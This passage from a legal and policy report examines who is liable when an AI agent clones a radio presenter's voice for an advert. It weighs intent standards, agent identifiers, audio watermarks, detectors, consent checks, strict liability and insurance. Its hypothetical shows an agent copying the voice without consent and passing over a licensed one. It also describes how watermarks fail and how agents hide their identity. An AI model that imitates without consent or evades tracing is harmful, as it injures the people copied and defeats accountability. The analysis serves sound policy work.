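Agents put on the market before the new directive's start date stay under the EU's 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive does not displace other claims, so it would not affect Manfred Lehmann's right to a licence fee under German law.

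### Judging software that has no intentions

Ayres and Balkin propose a way to avoid having to determine what an AI system knows. They note that the law already applies to people whose thoughts can't be observed and to companies, which have no single mind. The law sometimes ascribes an intention, for example by treating someone as having intended the near-certain results of an act. In other cases it disregards intention and compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done.

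They would apply both methods to AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a law requires a human to have knowledge or purpose, the people who design, maintain and use the program would have to act reasonably. In the kitchen advert example, a court would presume that the agent meant listeners to hear the presenter, since it had copied her voice from her own programmes. The retailer would then be liable under California's statute if it had been unreasonable to let the agent publish unchecked.

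Ayres and Balkin argue that requiring proof of a guilty mind protects human freedom. The US Supreme Court has said that people may censor themselves if they can be punished for an innocent mistake about what they say. A program has no freedom to protect and does not become afraid to speak, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to require the same proof for a program.

This argument is persuasive about programs but less so about the people who deploy them, who can fear liability. A satirist who lets an agent make and post sketches might stop if carelessness were enough to make them liable. Ayres and Balkin mostly keep the ordinary rules for a human who writes a prompt and publishes the result. The satirist is only partly in that position, because they chose the agent and its goal but not the sketch.

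Limiting the objective standard to advertising and trade would address much of this concern. New York already holds advertisers liable without proof of knowledge, and advertisers there can comply by getting written consent. Extending the rule to political speech would be riskier, because a mistaken lawsuit does more damage there and the speaker is less likely to have a legal department.

A standard of reasonable care can also leave the victim without compensation. Ayres and Balkin mention the case of Mark Walters, a radio host who ChatGPT falsely said had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent. A retailer that had tested its agent properly might win in the same way, even though it had used the presenter's voice to sell kitchens. A fairer rule would make the retailer pay a normal licence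 fee however careful it had been, as the Berlin court required of the YouTuber, and keep larger awards for companies that were careless or worse.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to say that an AI system acted intentionally. They cite experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing a goal and developed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. This would not make the agent a legal person. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they treat who has legal status as a separate question from whose conduct the law attributes to whom.

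Their approach would let a court look at what the agent did. If its log showed that it compared several presenters, picked the most trusted one and rejected a licensed voice as less effective, it would be hard to call the resemblance an accident. The court could then attribute the choice to the retailer, much as it would attribute an employee's. Ayres and Balkin's presumption is simpler and works without a log, which makes it better for small claims. A list of factors is more likely to lead to a dispute between expert witnesses that the presenter can't afford.

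*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for preventing the problem by designing agents to obey the law. Its concern is agents that can do things that would be illegal if a human did them. A law-following agent would have to act as though the consent rules applied to it, so it would ask the presenter for permission or use a licensed voice. This could protect people even where no court would find the deployer liable. But it depends on developers building agents this way and deployers leaving the safeguard in place, and the owner of an open-weight model can remove it.

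Making the agent a legal person would not fill the gap. The presenter could then sue it, but it might have no money, and its deployer could use it to avoid liability. Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. She points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have been legal persons, but always with human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. Some AI agents operate without such an officeholder. In scenario C, a court's theory of what the agent intended would not help the presenter until someone found the agent's owner.

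## Ways to make a responsible person findable

Agent identifiers, marks in the audio and record-keeping by cloning companies would all help trace a clone back to a person. Liability without proof of fault would instead make it easier to win against someone the claimant has already found. Compulsory insurance might pay a victim who never finds the person responsible.

### Identifiers for AI agents

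*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system its own ID. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information about the system, such as earlier incidents. If an agent started other agents to do some of its work, their IDs could link back to its own.

An ID of this kind need not name anybody. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a further step called identity binding, in which someone checks who a person or company is and links that identity to the agent. The paper compares this to a car's licence plate, which other drivers can read, though they need the registry to learn the owner's name.

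Take the radio presenter whose voice an agent cloned for an online shop, where the shop's owner had signed up for a hosted model under a false name. With identity binding, she could find the owner like this:

1. The company hosting the model checks its customer's identity and issues the agent an ID.
2. The agent presents the ID when it opens an account on the video site, with a digital signature that only the hosting company could have produced.
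3. The site checks the signature and stores the ID with the advert.
4. The presenter gets a court order. The site gives her the ID, and the hosting company gives her the customer's name.

Few agents could complete the second step today. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests to websites. Six agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent's signature identifies only the product, so the site would still have to ask OpenAI who the customer is.

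China has moved fastest on issuing IDs. On 26 June 2026, its market regulator released national standards for connecting agents, including a common identity system (Cao, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, 2026). By late July, agents in key industries had received more than 2,000 identity codes (Yicai, *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, 2026). The standards are voluntary. In September, a centre in Xiamen began a trial service that registers agents and verifies their identities, following one in Beijing (Xinhuanet, *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行*, 2026). The organisers mainly promise businesses lower costs and easier cooperation, which gives an impersonator no reason to register.

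American work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on how to connect agents to human users and keep reliable logs of what they do. But *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) limits the first project to agents that organisations run internally. It leaves "external agents from untrusted sources" for later, and those are the agents most likely to impersonate a stranger. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in August Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government did not yet have a unified way to identify AI agents across its agencies.

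Another possible issuer is the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees an international system of company identifiers. It proposes credentials that show which organisation sent an agent and what the agent may do (McConvey, 2026, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*). These would suit the kitchen retailer but not a person running an agent at home, because they identify organisations.

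The main weakness is that people who want to hide can leave the ID off. Chan and colleagues (2024) recommend only limited experiments, and say that services should still admit agents without IDs. A stricter site would first have to recognise those agents. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that an agent working inside a person's own browser may look exactly like that person. A site might therefore have to check every human user's identity to exclude unidentified agents reliably.

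Identifiers also create a privacy problem for people who have done nothing wrong. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) worries that different services could use identifiers to connect one person's activities. Her example is someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Airlines don't need to know most of that. An agent could use a different identifier on each site, with only the hosting company able to link those identifiers, but then a leak from that company would expose all of the person's activities at once.

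### How an audio watermark works

When someone downloads a clip and shares it elsewhere, an agent's ID stays on the website's servers, but a watermark stays in the clip because it is part of the sound. To add one, the cloning software makes tiny changes to the waveform that people can't hear but a matching detector can read. Some watermarks only show that a particular tool made the audio, while others carry a string of ones and zeros, which could be a customer number.

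In many recent watermarking schemes, engineers train one neural network to add a watermark to audio and another to detect it. During training, they compress or distort the audio between the two networks so that the first learns to produce watermarks that are more likely to survive everyday handling.

To read a mark, the detector extracts a string of binary digits from the clip and counts how many agree with the original string. Unmarked audio should agree on about half of them by chance. If the string has 32 digits and the detector requires at least 28 to agree, an unmarked clip will match a given string about once in 100,000 tries, assuming each digit behaves like a coin toss. That rate is low enough for a company that puts the same string in everything it makes. But if the company gives each of a million customers a different string, an unmarked clip will match about ten of them by chance.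 To identify a customer, the company therefore needs to use longer strings or require a nearly perfect match.

Watermarks usually survive ordinary handling. *NeuMark* (2026) compared its own new scheme with five others and found average detection rates of 67% to 98% after standard signal processing. *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test of nine schemes, using 22 kinds of alteration in 109 settings, and found that no scheme survived them all. The alterations included noise, compression, re-recording and processing by other AI models.

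Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, found that two leading watermarks, AudioSeal and WavMark, survive older methods of compression but rarely survive newer ones. Detectors found each watermark in every clip after MP3 or Opus compression, but in only 0.2% to 2.2% of clips after compression by four newer codecs based on neural networks. This is hardly better than chance, since the detectors were set to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked clips. Detectors found a new watermark, trained to withstand two of those codecs, in 63% to 84% of clips across all four, but it did slightly worse than the older watermarks on MP3. If phone and messaging apps adopt the newer codecs, many clips will lose their marks without anyone meaning to remove them.

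Watermarks also depend on the person running the software. A hosted service can mark every clip it produces, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make people keep the watermarking step.

### Signed records

A signed provenance record is information attached to a file, such as which tool made it, when, and what someone edited afterwards. The tool's maker signs the record cryptographically, so software can detect changes to it. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A signed record can hold far more information than a watermark and is harder to forge, but it is much easier to lose. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most ways of uploading a file strip the record out.

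A missing record proves very little. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a platform could treat a missing record as suspicious only if genuine recordings normally carried one. A valid record shows who signed the information, but not whether the information is true.

The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the two methods together. The watermark would carry a reference number that a platform could use to look up the signed record if uploading had stripped it from the file. The researchers still expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat the combination. They also warn that someone could add a mark to a genuine recording to make it look fake, which a politician could do to discredit a damaging tape.

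For the person copied, it matters more whom the mark identifies. According to Young and colleagues, California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden marks that give the provider's name, the system's version and the date. That would tell the radio presenter which company to ask, but not who its customer was. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) goes further and proposes hiding information about the user in the content, so that investigators could trace it after misuse. They would not have to ask the company who the user was, but even harmless jokes and anonymous political videos would carry a link to their makers. A mark that identifies the company, with a court order to make the company name its customer, seems a better balance.

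### Detecting clones that carry no mark

If a clip has no mark or record, a platform can only look for signs of cloning in the sound. Detectors work well on recordings that resemble their training data, but often badly on others. *AUDDT* (2025) tested one detector on many collections of speech. The detector's accuracy was above 90% on the standard collections, close to guessing on a collection of real-world speech, and 71% on average. Another detector scored 95.7% on a different real-world collection, according to *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026). A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on new clones.

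The most realistic test used deepfakes that circulated in 2024. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that leading audio detectors' scores on a standard measure fell by about half compared with earlier tests. A perfect detector scores 1 on that measure and guessing scores 0.5, so a fall of that size leaves little advantage over guessing. Commercial detectors may do better, although vendors' claims are hard to compare. Human listeners identify current synthetic speech about 69% of the time, according to a figure cited in a detection company's own report, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026).

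Even a good detector would flag many genuine recordings as clones on a large platform. Suppose 1% of clips contain a clone and the detector is right 95% of the time about both real and cloned speech. Out of 100,000 clips, it would catch 950 clones and wrongly flag 4,950 genuine recordings. Platforms can use a flag to choose clips for human review, but it is a poor reason to remove them automatically, and even a correct flag doesn't identify the person responsible.

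### Duties on cloning companies

A cloning company can do more than a platform, because it can refuse to make the clone. Lawmakers could require it to get proof of the speaker's consent, verify its customer's identity and keep records that a court could order it to disclose. China already requires identity checks. Consumer Reports tested six companies and found that most did little to confirm consent.

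A strong consent check would show a random sentence, have the speaker read it aloud within a few seconds, and compare that voice with the sample the customer uploaded. The kitchen retailer's agent could tick a box, but it could not find an existing recording of the presenter reading a newly chosen sentence. It would have to ask her to read it or use another tool to fake her voice. A short time limit makes faking harder but not impossible, since the fastest models can now generate speech almost instantly.

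The check would also turn away some people with good reasons to clone a voice. Someone who has lost their speech to illness may want to recreate their voice from old family videos, but can't read a new sentence aloud. A company could accept a doctor's letter or a video call instead, but this would take more staff time and involve more sensitive paperwork.

Customer checks and logs help when the consent check fails. A useful log would record the customer, the time, the evidence of consent and the watermark code for each clip. The presenter could then use the watermark to identify the company and the log to identify the customer. Chan and colleagues compare this kind of disclosure to an internet provider giving police information about a subscriber during a criminal investigation.

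She would still need a legal way to get the log. The subpoena in the proposed NO FAKES Act might not reach a cloning company that chose not to register with the Copyright Office. Congress could extend the subpoena to these companies and require a judge's review, which the bill lacks.

These duties would work best against careless businesses and casual pranksters, who tend to use whichever service is easiest. They would also help against anonymous customers of commercial services, if the identity check could catch a false name. A determined fraudster would switch to a foreign service or an open-weight model. Every honest customer, however, would have to trust the company with an identity document, a voice sample and a record of what they had made, and a thief who stole all three could use them to impersonate that customer. Companies could reduce this risk by deleting voice samples when a customer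 closes an account, and by paying a separate firm to check documents so that they never hold copies themselves.

### Liability without proof of fault

California's AB 316 already stops defendants from blaming the AI, but the claimant must still prove everything else. Strict liability would make a deployer or developer pay even if they had been careful.

The economic argument is that whoever can prevent the harm should bear its cost. For example, a retailer's agent might have a one in 500 chance of cloning somebody's voice in any campaign, when a licence for the voice would have cost €4,000. The average cost to the people copied would be €8 per campaign, so a €5 check by an employee would be worth making if it caught the problem. Under a negligence rule, a judge must decide whether a reasonable company would have made the check. Under strict liability, the retailer pays for the clone whether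 or not it made the check, so it has a reason to find the cheapest precaution, including ones a judge would never hear about.

By the same calculation, strict liability does little about hidden deployers. If only one victim in five can identify who was responsible, the retailer expects to pay €1.60 per campaign, so the €5 check no longer saves it money. Courts could restore the incentive to check by multiplying damages by five, but that wouldn't deter someone who is confident they will never be found.

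*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict liability serves victims better when there is no evidence of how a person and an AI system shared the decisions. Most claims by strangers lack that evidence, because strangers rarely see an agent's logs. Proposals to make developers strictly liable tend to concern much larger harms than a cloned voice in a kitchen advert. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers strict criminal offences for developers whose agents put whole societies at risk, by analogy with chemical companies that pollute waterways. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports strict liability for developers only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, and with a limit on the amount.

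Developers' strongest objection is that strict liability would end open-weight release. A company that gives a model away earns nothing from most copies, can't see what people do with them and can't recall them. If it had to pay for every unauthorised clone, no sensible insurer would cover it, and small developers would be the first to stop releasing models. The public would also lose some privacy, because people who run a model at home don't have to send recordings of themselves or their families to a company.

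This is a good argument against making the original developer pay, but it doesn't apply to the deployer. The kitchen retailer chose to run an agent and profited from the advert, whichever model the agent used. A legislature could therefore impose strict liability on businesses that use agents to advertise or sell, and leave anyone who only published a model under ordinary negligence and product liability law. Ending open-weight release would also achieve less than a legislature might expect, because people have already downloaded capable cloning models.

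### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would ensure that a liable deployer could pay. It might also make deployers more careful, because insurers can charge less to customers who take precautions. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI insurance will develop as cyber insurance did, with premiums tied to specific safety practices. An insurer could offer the retailer a discount if an employee approved every advert and the agent kept a log. The insurer would also know who its customer was, so an advertising platform that asked for a policy number could trace the deployer through the insurer.

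A general insurance requirement would be excessive, since most agents never publish anything. A narrower rule could apply to businesses whose agents buy adverts or contact the public. Some businesses may already be covered, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far.

People who are hiding would not buy an insurance policy. Car insurance has the same problem. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through a levy, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund could pay the radio presenter a licence fee even if nobody found the agent's owner. Honest policyholders would pay for the fund, and it would need a way to reject claims from people who had cloned their own voices. The fund would not take down the advert or stop the agent from making another.

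### Careless deployers, hidden deployers and privacy

| Proposal | If the deployer is careless | If the deployer is hiding | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Confirm whose agent it was | Help only if platforms refuse or restrict accounts without them | Sites may be able to connect one person's activities |
| Watermarks and signed records | Show which tool made the clip | Help if a commercial tool made the clip and the mark survives | Low if they name the tool, high if they identify the user |
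| Consent checks | Prevent many clones | Push the deployer towards other tools | Companies hold voice samples |
| Customer checks and logs | Provide evidence of what happened | Can expose a commercial service's customer, but not someone using a private model | Companies hold identity details and a history of use |
| No-fault liability | Removes the need to prove knowledge or carelessness | No help until someone finds the deployer | Little |
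| Compulsory insurance | Makes sure there is money to pay | Helps only with a fund for untraced deployers | Insurers may ask for agents' logs |

Lawmakers could reduce the loss of privacy by starting with advertising, because advertisers have a weaker claim to anonymity than critics or whistleblowers. A platform that verifies the identity of everyone who buys an advert does not need to know whether a human or an agent placed the order. The presenter could then get the buyer's name in many cases where an agent used her voice to sell something. This would not help a teacher whose cloned voice appears in a free clip from a throwaway account, and extending the checks to everyone who posts would take anonymity away from many people who never impersonate anybody.
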